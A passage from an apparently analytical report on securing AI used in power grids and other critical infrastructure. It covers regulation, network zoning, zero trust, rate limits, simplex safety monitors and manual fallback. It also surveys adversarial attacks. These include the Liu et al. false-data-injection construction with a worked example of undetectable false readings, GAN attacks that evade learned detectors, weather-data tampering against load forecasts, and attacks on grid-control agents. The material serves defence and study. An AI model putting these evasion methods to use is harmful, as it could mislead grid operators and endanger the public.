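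The Act's general wording can also fit a sector badly. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended text, shows that the definition of a serious incident includes a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A six-hour blackout is serious but reversible, so it might count only if it also seriously harmed people, property or the environment. NERC's 15-minute test fits the way grids fail much better.

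### Gaps, repeated work and slow revision

Suppliers have good reasons to dislike separate rules for each sector. Mike Woods, a security executive at the energy equipment maker GE Vernova, made their case to an industry board in July 2026. Internet Security Alliance's *Trusted AI for the Energy and Industrial Sector* (2026) summarises his talk. His company manages tens of thousands of suppliers and sells to customers under many regulators. He wants industries to develop shared patterns for governing AI instead of "every industry reinventing in isolation". For example, they could share lists of the AI components in a product, validated datasets and the results of government testing. The board also discussed smaller utilities that cannot afford continuous testing of their own.

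Separate rules also leave gaps where sectors meet. A company that controls the charging of thousands of electric cars affects the grid, but its equipment belongs partly to the transport sector. An attacker could make all those cars start charging at once, and a vehicle regulator that approved each car would have no particular reason to check for that risk.

Sector rules are slow to revise, but so are common rules. In aviation, EASA published its AI roadmap in May 2023 and was still consulting on detailed specifications more than two years later. The European Union postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties partly because the shared standards were late and national authorities were not ready. Until new rules arrive, a sector regulator with existing powers can still refuse an unsafe product under its current rules.

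Supporters of separate rules can accept much of what Woods proposes, as long as each regulator can still refuse a product. For energy specifically, Woods himself prioritizes a way to isolate one compromised component in an operational network without shutting down the whole site. That would matter far less to a police force, which can do without a camera for a day.

The EU is now trying to combine common requirements with sector rules for machinery. In July 2026 it removed machines from the group to which the Act applies directly and chose what the amendment calls a "sectoral approach". The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery rules, and these requirements must give protection consistent with the Act and apply by 2 August 2028. Until the machinery rules have their own AI standards, manufacturers can use the ones written for the Act.

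## The case for securing what surrounds the model

A common framework and a sector rule would both require somebody to show that a model is secure enough. People who hold the third view doubt that anyone can, so they would assume that an attacker will eventually fool the model and design the rest of the system to keep the damage small. This requires limits on what the model may decide, along with ordinary industrial security to control who can access the model and which systems it can access. The approach suits operators who have nobody able to evaluate a neural network but have plenty of engineers who know which breakers must stay closed.

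### Zones, conduits and zero trust

IEC 62443 is the main series of standards for industrial security. An operator following it groups equipment with similar security needs into zones and lists the permitted paths between them, called conduits. Firewalls block all other traffic between zones. The operator also sets a target security level for each zone, from 1 (protection against accidental misuse) to 4 (protection against skilled attackers with large resources).

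Suppose a utility wants to use a model to predict transformer failures. It could put the sensors and protective relays in one zone, the store of past readings in a second and the model in a third. A conduit would carry readings from the store to the model. If no conduit ran from the model to the relays, an intruder who took over the model could not use it to trip a breaker.

In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, says that companies following these standards "should have little risk from embedded AI". He reasons that the firewall would block any connection from a device's built-in AI that the operator had not explicitly allowed. He is right about unapproved connections, but the claim is too broad. A conduit restricts who may send data but does not check whether the data are true, so false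 readings from a tampered sensor would reach the model by an approved path. If the model and the controller share a zone, a bad command could reach the controller without crossing a boundary.

Many operators also don't know what their AI can affect. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026) reports on a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, which found that 26% of AI systems already operating in OT could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. Respondents were unsure about another 26%. These systems typically combine an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor's equipment, and none of the companies involved documents whether the combination can send commands. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) describes a separate survey in which only 11.9% of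 respondents had formally mapped which AI decisions could affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operations. Nozomi sells OT security and co-sponsored that survey, so it has an interest in alarming figures, but the SANS results suggest a similar problem.

Zero trust goes further than zoning by checking identity and permission for each request, even from inside the network, on the assumption that an intruder has already got in. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), published in April by CISA and four other US government bodies, calls perimeter defences insufficient but says that applying office-style zero trust wholesale to OT is "neither reasonable nor feasible". OT equipment can stay in service for decades, often keeps few logs, and may use protocols that engineers cannot scan without risking an outage.

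The US National Security Agency (NSA) followed on 8 October with its own guidance, mainly for defence networks. It set no deadline in its announcement, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology*. ExecutiveGov reports that the NSA also sees new attack surfaces wherever organisations add AI to operational technology.

Under zero trust, a maintenance model's account could be limited to reading transformer temperatures. CISA and its partners recommended in December 2025 that operators log an AI system under its own identity, so that investigators can separate its actions from those of staff and other machines. Old controllers often lack the computing power to run zero-trust checks, so a gateway in front of them may have to run the checks instead. Automatic responses are riskier in operational technology than in an office. Walid Dimachkie of the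 security company Appgate warned at a December event that an automatic fix might interrupt a process that supplies clean water to a base, according to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure*.

The nine agencies prefer pushing data out of the OT network for the same reason. Readings leave by a one-way transfer to an intermediate store, where staff can audit them, and the model works from that copy. This works well for load forecasts and maintenance predictions, because a person can take the results back to the OT network. It can't work for a model that adjusts equipment continuously, since its commands have to enter that network.

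Cameras need securing as much as controllers do. In Help Net Security's *The energy sector's OT cybersecurity talent is retiring* (2026), Shankar Somasundaram, who runs the device-inventory company Asimily, says that plants may lock down their core equipment but treat cameras and building sensors as an afterthought. An intruder can use a neglected camera to reach the rest of the plant. Some operators have not yet taken basic precautions. Greig (2026) reports in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* that many of the devices hit in recent attacks on American water systems had default passwords or none, and were not separated from the rest of the network.

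### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Supporters of this view also argue that research on adversarial examples has focused on the wrong attackers. Many published attacks use gradients, which measure how a small change in each part of a model's input would affect its output. An attacker who knows the model fully can follow the gradient to find the most damaging alteration. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) contend that attackers outside the laboratory use much simpler tactics. The team included researchers from universities, Meta and the security company Norton.

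Apruzzese and colleagues base their argument partly on 100 phishing pages that a commercial detector had trouble classifying. They also analysed entries to a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors. If their conclusion also holds for infrastructure, a utility with a limited budget should fix its passwords and network boundaries before it pays for defences against gradient attacks.

Later work on network intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic, mostly supports them. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) says that earlier reviews ignored how modern models change over time. An attack calculated against last month's detector may fail after retraining. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives further reasons. Outsiders cannot read a deployed detector's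 gradients and have no ready way to query it. The features it measures also depend on one another, so an attacker cannot freely change one without affecting others. The paper considers the most practical attacks to be blind changes, which need no knowledge of the model and no queries.

The attacks in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) use gradients, but the paper acknowledges that a real attacker might instead try random changes to a file, keep whichever works best and repeat. This is slower, because the gradient shows which parts of the file matter most, but it still exploits the model. Attackers may therefore be targeting models even though gradients are absent from real incidents, so operators should test first against simple methods such as random changes.

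The evidence also comes mostly from phishing and network traffic. It applies fairly well to a grid operator's forecasting model, which is about as hard to query as an intrusion detector, but less well to cars, which an attacker can buy and study. Only one person needs to compute the gradient for an attack. If that person publishes the result as a printable pattern, anyone can copy it without knowing any mathematics.

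### Inputs from strangers

Zoning refuses messages from unapproved senders, but a street camera has to accept light from everyone who walks past, and a car has to respond to signs, pedestrians and other vehicles its maker never approved. Even if an operator encrypts the link from the camera, authenticates every device and logs every request, the system will still deliver a picture of an adversarial shirt intact to the face matcher or pedestrian detector.

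Network security can at least limit the damage when a model is fooled. A substation might let face recognition open only the outer door and require a card for the control room, so that fooling the camera would not be enough to reach it. This kind of separation is harder in a robotaxi, because the output of its perception system has to reach the brakes within a fraction of a second. So for cameras and cars, more of the protection has to come from limits on what the model is allowed to do.

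### Limits on authority

A model poses the least risk when it can only read data and make recommendations. With more authority, it could change equipment settings within fixed limits, and with full authority it could change them freely. CISA and its partners oppose letting large language models make safety decisions in operational technology (OT). They also worry that automated decisions link actions more tightly, which raises the risk that one failure sets off others.

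When a model only gives advice, the agencies suggest putting its recommendations through the plant's existing process for approving changes. They are more cautious about models that directly influence control, because a problem can escalate before an operator notices. For these models, they recommend safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors and points at which a person has to step in.

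Software can enforce some of the limits. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report on AI threats, recommends several checks between the AI and the controller, according to Help Net Security. The checks would reject values outside the equipment's limits, cap the speed of any change, flag anything unusual and require a person's approval for changes that affect safety. If *u* is the setting that the model requests, the first two amount to:

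*u*min ≤ *u* ≤ *u*max and |*u*new − *u*old| ≤ *r* × Δ*t*

Here *r* is the fastest permitted rate of change and Δ*t* is the time since the last change. For example, a power station might be able to run between 200 and 500 megawatts and change its output by up to 10 megawatts a minute. If a compromised model sends a command to jump from 300 to 480 megawatts, the request is within range, but the rate limit spreads the increase over 18 minutes, which gives staff time to question it. The checks protect the power station better than they protect the grid, because an output of 480 megawatts is safe for the station but may be wrong for the grid at that moment.

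Human approval can catch this sort of error if the person has the time and information to judge. Someone who has approved several hundred sound recommendations will probably approve the next one with less thought. Approval also covers only what the model puts forward. A police officer can reject a false face match, but if the system misses a wanted person, it raises no alert for the officer to review.

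### The simplex design

Some decisions must be made too quickly for a person to approve them. For these, engineers can use a simplex design, which backs up a complex, unverified AI controller with a simple, verified one. The AI runs the machine in normal conditions. A monitor repeatedly checks whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe if it took over at the next check. If it couldn't, the monitor switches control to it immediately.

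Let *S* be the set of safe states, and let *R* be the subset from which the simple controller can always keep the machine inside *S*. The monitor allows a command from the AI only if every state that could result before the next check lies in *R*. The engineers then have to prove that the monitor and the simple controller work, but not that the neural network does.

For a car, the simple controller might brake in a straight line. A car travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) and braking at 5 metres per second squared stops in *v*²/(2*a*) = 400/10 = 40 metres. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks. The monitor therefore has to take over when a stationary obstacle is about 42 metres ahead, and earlier if the AI might be accelerating or the road is wet.

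The proof holds only if the measured distance is right. A monitor that relies on the same camera as the AI will register a clear road whenever the AI does, so it won't intervene. It needs its own source of information, such as radar, that is hard to spoof at the same time as the camera. The design also needs a safe state. A car can usually stop, although a stalled car can block a fire engine. A grid's simple controller must be able to run the grid, not just shut it down. The design doesn't fit face recognition, which has no physical state to protect.

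The December 2025 guidance contains a looser version of the idea. CISA and its partners want operators to set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems, such as when the AI's output falls below a performance standard. Such a threshold is much easier to add to an existing plant, but it triggers a switch only after measurable performance has dropped, when a fast-moving machine may already be in an unsafe state.

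### Running without the model

All of these designs need a working fallback. On 5 May 2026 CISA launched CI Fortify, an initiative that asks infrastructure operators to prepare for a conflict in which they lose their outside connections. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the agency as saying that operators should assume "threat actors will have some access to the OT network". CISA wants them to be able to disconnect from other networks and still serve critical customers, such as military bases, for weeks to months. It also wants them to document their systems, back up important files, and practise replacing equipment or running it by hand in case isolation fails. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *CI Fortify* (2025), an earlier programme of the same name, sets a three-month target for isolation.

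The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* advises operators to plan for losing cloud-hosted tools and vendor support, so an AI model that runs in a supplier's data centre would be unavailable from the first day. A model on the operator's own site would keep running, but one that forecasts demand might lose its weather data just as wartime conditions made its training data less relevant. JP Castellanos of the security company Binary Defense writes in POWER that most utilities are less isolated than they assume.

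Isolation can also interfere with zero trust, because the system that verifies users' identities may be on the office network that the operator has just disconnected. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* advises water companies to find and remove such dependencies in advance, and to keep a paper copy of the isolation plan.

Few operators are confident they could run critical processes by hand for long. SANS surveyed 696 practitioners for a separate 2026 report on industrial security, covered in Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026). Only 15% thought they could keep critical processes running safely by hand for more than two days if they lost centralised control. A further 34% thought they could partly do so, and 40% were unsure. Yet every security chief in a smaller companion sample expected to keep operating through a complete compromise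 of the company's IT.

The chiefs may be overconfident because their planning exercises often leave out the people who would do the work. Only 58% of the exercises required plant managers and frontline staff to take part, while 83% required corporate IT security. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* reports that SANS recommends an annual test with the operators who would run the plant by hand. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, from an industry group called the OT Cyber Coalition, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants to argue that the US government should treat this kind of resilience as a central aim of AI security policy.

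The SANS question behind the 15% figure was about losing all centralised control, which makes it a harsh test of readiness for an AI failure. A utility that loses one forecasting model still has its control system and can go back to its older forecasting software if it has kept it running. Going back is harder once the company has retired that software and the people who knew how to use it have left.

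## Can false data mislead grid estimation and forecasting?

A fallback only helps if operators notice that something is wrong. In a false data injection attack, the attacker tries to keep them from noticing by altering grid measurements so that the false readings agree with one another and the grid looks normal. These attacks work against software that control rooms used long before machine learning, and researchers have since extended them to detectors based on machine learning. Other researchers have tampered with the inputs of models that forecast demand or assess whether the grid is stable.

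### How operators estimate the state of a grid

Operators can't measure everything they need to know about a grid. Meters report voltages and power flows at many points, but all have small errors and some fail. Software called a state estimator combines the readings with a model of the network to estimate the most likely condition of the whole grid. Operators use the result to check whether the grid could survive the loss of a line or a generator and to decide how much each power station should produce.

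In the simplified linear version of the problem, the readings *z* depend on the state *x* as follows:

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

The state is a list of unknowns, such as the voltage angle at each bus (a point where lines, generators or customers connect). The matrix *H* describes how each reading depends on each unknown, and engineers calculate it from the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines. The last term, *e*, is the meters' error. A grid has more readings than unknowns, so usually no state fits all of them exactly, and the estimator picks the state with the smallest total squared error. If all the meters are equally accurate, that estimate is:

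*x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*H*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*z*

If some meters are more accurate than others, the estimator gives them more weight.

The residual, *z* − *Hx̂*, is the difference between the actual readings and the readings that the estimate implies. A broken meter's reading is usually inconsistent with the others and makes the residual large, so the software raises an alarm when the residual's length, ‖*z* − *Hx̂*‖, exceeds a threshold *τ*. Engineers set *τ* according to how many false alarms they can accept.

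Suppose a tiny grid has one unknown, whose true value is 10, and three perfect meters. Two measure the unknown directly and the third measures twice its value, so *H* = (1, 1, 2) and the readings are (10, 10, 20). The formula reduces to (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + 2*z*₃)/6, which gives 10.

An attacker now raises the first reading to 13. The estimate becomes 63/6 = 10.5, which implies readings of (10.5, 10.5, 21). The residual is (2.5, −0.5, −1), with length √7.5, or about 2.74. If meter errors normally have a standard deviation of 1, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is about 2.45, so the attack triggers the alarm. Allowing only 1% false alarms raises the threshold to about 3.03, and the same attack goes undetected, though it moves the estimate by only 0.5.

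The attacker does much better by changing all three readings to what they would be if the true value were 13.

| Readings changed | Readings | Estimate | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (10, 10, 20) | 10 | 0 |
| First only | (13, 10, 20) | 10.5 | 2.74 |
| First two | (13, 13, 20) | 11 | 3.46 |
| All three, consistently | (13, 13, 26) | 13 | 0 |

### False readings that fit the grid

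Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that the same trick works on any grid that the linear equation describes. The attacker chooses an error *c* to put into the estimate and adds *a* = *Hc* to the readings. The estimate moves from *x̂* to *x̂* + *c*, and the new residual is:

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

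This is the same as the original residual, so the false readings pass the check if the genuine ones would have. In the example above, *c* is 3 and *a* is (3, 3, 6). The proof also holds when the meters are noisy, because the attacker does not change the noise. Engineers already had methods for handling several bad readings that support one another, but Liu and colleagues point out that all of these methods used the same residual test to detect bad readings.

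The attacker has to know *H*, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is generally hard to obtain, and change the right readings before the estimator uses them. In the three-meter grid, the attacker needs to change all three readings because each depends on the unknown. If the utility protects any one meter, the only consistent false vector is zero.

A meter reading in a real grid depends on only a few nearby unknowns, so the attacker can leave most meters alone. Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on IEEE test systems, the standard model networks researchers use to compare methods. The largest had 300 buses and 1,122 meters. The attacker usually needed to control only 10 meters to put a chosen false value into one unknown. That number is small enough to concern a utility, but the attacker needs 10 particular meters, and several more steps would have to follow before a wrong value for one unknown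 led to a blackout.

Real power flows are not linear, which makes the attack harder. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026), written for a task force of the engineering society IEEE, gives the nonlinear version. If *h* is the function that turns a state into readings, *x̂* is the estimated state and Δ is the error the attacker wants, the attacker adds *h*(*x̂* + Δ) − *h*(*x̂*) to the readings. This change depends on *x̂*, so the attacker needs a good idea of the grid's current condition as well as its layout, whereas in the linear case the same false vector would work at any time of day.

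Later researchers have tried to design attacks that don't require knowing *H*. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (2026) cites several, including some that use past measurements. The three-meter grid shows why this might work. If the readings go from (10, 10, 20) to (12, 12, 24) over an hour, the difference is (2, 2, 4), which is a multiple of *H*. Someone who could watch the meters for long enough would learn which changes are consistent without seeing a plan of the grid. They would still need a way to write false values to the meters.

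A successful attack could cost money or damage equipment. According to Zografopoulos and colleagues, false data that make a line look weaker than it is would lead operators to run more expensive power stations to relieve congestion that doesn't exist. If the data instead understate a line's load, operators could overload it.

### Learned detectors and how attackers evade them

Since the residual test can't catch consistent false data, researchers have added machine-learning detectors that look for other signs. A jump from 10 to 13 may leave no residual but might still be unusual for that hour or combination of meters. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, describe such detectors as effective against false data that get past the conventional check. But an attacker can also evade these detectors by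 adding a further small change to the false readings.

Attack methods from image recognition work badly against grid detectors because they change each input separately, without making the altered readings agree with one another. Zografopoulos and colleagues describe a test in which stronger changes quickly fooled an image classifier while the picture still looked much the same. When researchers tried the method on a grid detector, the residual grew each time they strengthened the attack, and the residual test detected the attack before it could reliably fool the detector. The residual test is therefore still useful, even though it can't detect every attack.

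A more careful attacker can satisfy both checks by keeping the extra change consistent as well. In the linear model, that means adding *Hd* to the original *Hc*, where *d* is the extra error that helps to fool the detector. The estimate then moves by *c* + *d* instead of *c*. An attacker who wanted the control room to see 13 might have to settle for 11.5, because 13 would look too unusual to the detector. Zografopoulos and colleagues report that, in existing studies, attacks that evaded detection more often generally kept less of their intended effect. An evasion rate alone can therefore make an attack look more dangerous than it is.

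*Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) tests eight attacks against ten learned detectors and two conventional residual checks. The paper's new attack uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network learns to produce false data while another learns to tell them from genuine data. It assumes the attacker has limited knowledge of the grid. On average, the new attack evaded the learned detectors 82% of the time when the attacker controlled 10% of the sensors, 88% with 30%, 89% with 60% and 78% with all of them.

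The design constrains the false readings to fit the grid's physics. Training under such a constraint usually makes the readings nearly consistent with that physics, but it does not guarantee exact consistency the way *a* = *Hc* does in the linear model. Detectors that used physical consistency as one of their inputs did best. On average, the eight attacks evaded the strongest of these detectors 10.8% of the time.

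The new attack's evasion rate was far above the 10.8% average, at 72.7% even against whichever detector was hardest to fool in each run. If all eight attacks count equally in that average, the other seven evaded the strongest detector only about 2% of the time on average. So the physics-based features worked very well against those seven attacks but poorly against the new one, which also took physics into account.

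The attacker in this study also has far more access than the one in Liu and colleagues' 2009 study. Ten percent of the sensors in the 1,122-meter test grid would be about 112 meters, while the 2009 attacker usually needed 10.

Generated data can also be too clean. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) notes that some earlier attacks produced by deep learning did not necessarily pass even the residual test, and it looks for a statistical signature in those that do. Real meters almost always disagree slightly, so readings such as (13, 13, 26), which leave no residual at all, should make an engineer suspicious. The 2009 attack avoids this problem by adding the false vector to genuine readings, which already contain noise.

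Chen and colleagues try to stop attackers from tuning their data to one fixed detector. They use a pool of different models to classify the readings together, since a change that evades one model often fails against another. In simulations on IEEE test systems, the pool detected these attacks with up to 94.2% accuracy, and more than 99% when the researchers combined it with deliberate changes to the grid's physical settings.

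### Tampering with a load forecast

A load forecast depends partly on data from outside the utility, especially weather data. No equation like *z* = *Hx* relates a temperature reading to the grid's own meters, so the residual test can't check it. Detecting altered weather data requires other checks, which the utility may not have.

*Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) examines what false data could do after a blackout. A utility restores power in stages and must forecast how much demand each stage will add. This is hard, partly because heaters, refrigerators and other equipment all start at once and briefly draw more power than usual. If the forecast is too low, local generators may be unable to supply the reconnected customers.

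The forecasting models in the study used 72 hours of past load, time and weather data. Chao and colleagues altered only the weather data, which utilities often get from other companies over outside networks. The attack calculated how strongly each of the 288 weather values (four per hour) affected the forecast and changed only the most influential ones.

Changing 10 of the 288 values increased the mean squared error more than a standard attack that does not pick out the most influential values. On average, the increase was 2.4 times as large for one type of neural network and 3.4 times as large for another. The effect varied widely between buildings. For the first network, the error rose by 0.10 on the study's scale for the lowest-use homes and by 2.26 for full-service restaurants. Changing 100 values instead of 10 raised the error increase for restaurants only to 3.98, so a few values accounted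 for most of it.

The team then used the false forecasts to plan how to restore a simulated local network, a modified version of the IEEE 123-bus test feeder. Faults had split the network into four microgrids, sections that can run on their own generation. The team tampered with the forecasts for seven buses and checked whether each plan would work with the true demand.

| Microgrid | Buses with false forecasts | Fewest changed values that caused a failure | Stage that failed | Demand left without power |
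|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No failure | None | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 21.6% |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 81.0% |

The plan failed because the generators had too little room to adjust, not because the false forecasts changed the order in which it reconnected customers. In a test with eight changed values, the second-stage plan for microgrid 4 assumed a demand of 2,822 kilowatts, but the true demand was 2,844. Under the study's limits, the generation needed to cover the difference could not increase fast enough. An error of 21 kilowatts in the first stage caused no trouble because the limit on the rate of change did not yet apply.

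A difference of 22 kilowatts is less than 1% of the demand, and forecasts are often wrong by more than that without any attack, particularly after a blackout. Chao and colleagues assume that the forecast would otherwise be accurate, which lets them isolate the effect of the tampering. But an ordinary forecasting error of the same size would have made the same plan fail, so the result is at least as much a warning about planning with too little spare capacity. They recommend keeping more generation in reserve during restoration, which would help against both tampering and ordinary forecasting errors.

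The 81% figure means that the simulated plan could no longer meet its constraints, not that 81% of customers in a real town stayed without power. A real crew could reconnect fewer customers at a time if it saw that generators were under strain. The study still goes further than most work on forecasting attacks because it measures how the forecast error affects the supply of power.

### Misjudging whether voltages will recover

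After a short circuit, voltages have to recover within seconds. Electric motors can slow the recovery because they draw a lot of current while they get back to speed. Detailed simulations can predict whether the grid will recover, but they depend on accurate models of equipment, which are becoming harder to build. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to classify the grid as stable or unstable using readings from phasor measurement units (PMUs), which take precisely timed measurements across the grid.

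Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) attacked a model of this kind in *QSTAformer*. Their model combines a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, with quantum circuits simulated on an ordinary computer. It was more than 99% accurate on normal data and worked best with 0.09 seconds of readings. If it classifies the grid as unstable, the proposed system starts emergency measures immediately. A wrong classification could therefore trigger those measures needlessly or delay them until it was too late.

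The attacks changed the PMU voltage readings by 1%, 3% or 5% of the normal voltage. In the gray-box tests, one method cut the model's accuracy to about 20%, and two others made accuracy collapse completely as the changes grew. Random guessing between two answers would be right about half the time, so the attacks were pushing the model towards the wrong answer rather than just making its output random.

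Li and colleagues say that changes of this size fall within the normal error of a PMU. That is believable for 1% changes but less so for 5%, because the usual accuracy limit for a PMU in steady conditions is 1%. An operator might notice the larger changes by comparing neighbouring units. Attackers can also corrupt PMU data by faking the satellite signals that the units use for timing. Zografopoulos and colleagues cite experiments, with real equipment connected to a simulated grid, in which false timing signals corrupted the measured phase angles. The attacks on QSTAformer changed voltage magnitudes instead.

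The researchers then used adversarial training, which raised the model's average accuracy under attack to about 95% and lowered its accuracy on normal data by less than five percentage points. However, they tested it against the same three attack methods they had used in training. Zografopoulos and colleagues warn that fixed defences like this mostly protect against attacks their designers have already seen. A grid runs continuously for years, which gives an intruder time to study the detector and adapt.

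The accuracy figures also depend on artificial data. Li and colleagues began with 2,040 simulated cases from the IEEE 39-bus test system and used an algorithm to label the 1,150 in which the grid's stability was unclear. They then added synthetic examples to bring the total to 10,000 cases. An accuracy of 99% therefore means close agreement with labels that partly came from another algorithm. The collapse in accuracy under attack is still informative, because the attacks reversed answers that the model had got right on the same kind of data.

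### Whether outsiders can query the models

Researchers disagree about whether an outsider could learn enough to carry out such an attack. Li and colleagues leave out black-box attacks, citing their "limited threat level in power systems". They argue that such attacks need many queries, reveal little about the model and are easy to detect in critical infrastructure. Chao and colleagues consider black-box attacks more practical for load forecasting. They argue that utilities increasingly run forecasts on cloud platforms, where an attacker could query the model without breaking into the utility's network.

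Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a black-box attack. In the gray-box attacks that Li and colleagues describe, the attacker knows what kind of data the model takes and repeatedly adjusts the input after seeing the model's output. Many researchers would call this a black-box attack with some background knowledge. The attack also requires the repeated queries that Li and colleagues give as a reason to dismiss black-box attacks.

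How easily an attacker can reach a model depends on where it runs. A stability model that reads data from phasor measurement units (PMUs) would normally run inside the operator's network, but a forecasting service in the cloud is easier to reach. CISA and its partners recommend one-way data transfers, which would keep an intruder in such a service from reaching the controllers but would not protect the forecast itself.

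An attacker would need more than access to the service. The method in the restoration study uses two queries to estimate the influence of each weather value, so covering all 288 values takes 576 queries at every step of the attack. A supplier that counts queries per customer could notice that many. The queries would also have to include plausible recent load data. The attacker would then need to change the weather data on its way to the real forecast, which requires a separate break-in or a weather supplier with poor security.

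Chao and colleagues support their claim about outside queries by citing a general paper on cloud-based smart grids, not an actual case of such queries. Li and colleagues give no measurements of how quickly a grid operator would detect repeated queries. The forecasting study's argument is stronger for models that run in the cloud, and the QSTAformer paper's is stronger for models kept in the control room, but neither study tests its assumption about access.

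None of the attacks on estimators, detectors, forecasts or stability models described here took place on a working grid. The proof by Liu and colleagues doesn't depend on simulation, but their figure of 10 meters does, as do all the failure rates for restoration and voltage stability. Zografopoulos and colleagues report that detectors tested only in idealised grid models often fail under real measurement noise, delays and protection equipment. Attacks designed in the same models could fail for the same reasons. A utility can check access much more easily than the failure rates, by finding out who can send inputs to its forecasting service and whether anyone verifies the weather data before the model uses it.

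## Can AI that controls the grid or advises its operators be misled?

A wrong estimate or forecast does harm only when somebody acts on it. Researchers have built AI agents that would respond to estimates and forecasts by switching lines and changing the output of power stations, and language-model assistants that would recommend such actions to an operator. Tests have shown that attackers can mislead both, though none of these tests used a working grid.

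### Contests for agents that run a grid

The agents learn by reinforcement learning, trying actions in a simulator and coming to favour those that earn more reward. Several of the best-known agents come from the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) contests. At each step, which represents five minutes, the agent receives the grid's power flows, generation, demand and layout. It can connect or disconnect lines, change generators' output, or rearrange the connections inside a substation to shift power away from an overloaded line.

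The agent has to keep the grid running, typically for three days, at the lowest cost. The cost includes energy lost in the lines and changes to generators' output, and a blackout costs far more than either. The organisers convert the result to a score: −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for doing nothing, and 80 for completing a scenario, with up to 20 more for keeping costs down.

Human operators follow the N-1 rule, which means planning for the loss of any single line or power station. Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), who worked for the French transmission operator RTE, describe in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* how they brought this rule into one of the 2020 contests. They added an opponent that disconnected one line for four hours, once every 24 hours. It picked the line at random from a set of ten, favouring heavily loaded ones.

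Three agents from that contest scored 71, 64 and 74 without the opponent, and 61, 52 and 45 with it. A top agent from another 2020 contest, which had no opponent, fell from 58 to 19. Practice against an opponent therefore seems to help, although Omnes and colleagues had only one strong agent from the other contest for comparison.

### Attacks that disconnect lines

In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained an adversary to choose which power lines to disconnect, rewarding it for lowering the score of a contest-winning grid-control agent. The adversary could disconnect one line every 50 steps, or roughly every four hours, and could choose from about a sixth of the lines. The team excluded lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout.

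The table shows the results for the KAIST agent, which won the contest that had no opponent. The last two columns show the agent's results after adversarial training, in which it practised against the learned adversary.

| How the adversary chose lines | Score | Hours before blackout (maximum 72) | Score after training | Hours after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 41.2 | 62 | 56.3 | 72 |
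| At random | −72.1 | 5.4 | −24.1 | 26 |
| At random, favouring loaded lines | −72.9 | 3.7 | −16.3 | 35 |
| By learning | −76.5 | 3.8 | −39.0 | 28 |

Cutting lines at random did nearly as much damage to this agent as learned attacks did. Its main weakness was that it coped badly with any loss of lines, which a storm could expose as easily as an attacker. Training helped a lot and even improved the agent's score when there was no attack. But the trained agent still usually suffered a blackout within a day and a half of the attacks starting.

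Training the adversary made more difference against the winner of the contest that did include an opponent. That agent normally lasted the full three days, but it survived about nine hours of random cuts and only 35 minutes against the learned adversary. The study's adversaries struck almost six times as often as the contest's opponent, which probably explains part of the drop in survival time.

An adversary trained on the KAIST agent cut the survival of another agent, which it had not trained on, from 38 hours to 8. Pan and colleagues conclude that keeping an agent's code secret is not enough protection. However, anyone who can disconnect a transmission line every four hours could do serious harm whether AI or people run the grid, so the study is better evidence of how agents handle lost lines than of a likely attack on AI.

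### Attacks that falsify the agent's readings

An intruder who can alter data but cannot open a breaker could still mislead an agent. In *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) changed the agent's inputs by about 5% without disconnecting any lines. Their black-box attack moved each input slightly up and down, compared the outputs, and kept the direction that did more harm. They assumed that bad-data detection would miss such small changes.

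Researchers tested two learned controllers that regulate voltage on a 39-bus grid, along with a conventional controller that plans with an approximate physical model. Rewards were negative, so a figure closer to zero was better. The attack lowered the learned controllers' rewards from −2.9 to −15.4 and from −1.4 to −8.2, but the conventional controller's reward fell only from −1.4 to −2.4. In a smaller simulation, false readings made a learned controller charge a battery during peak demand, which overloaded a line for more than eight hours in a day.

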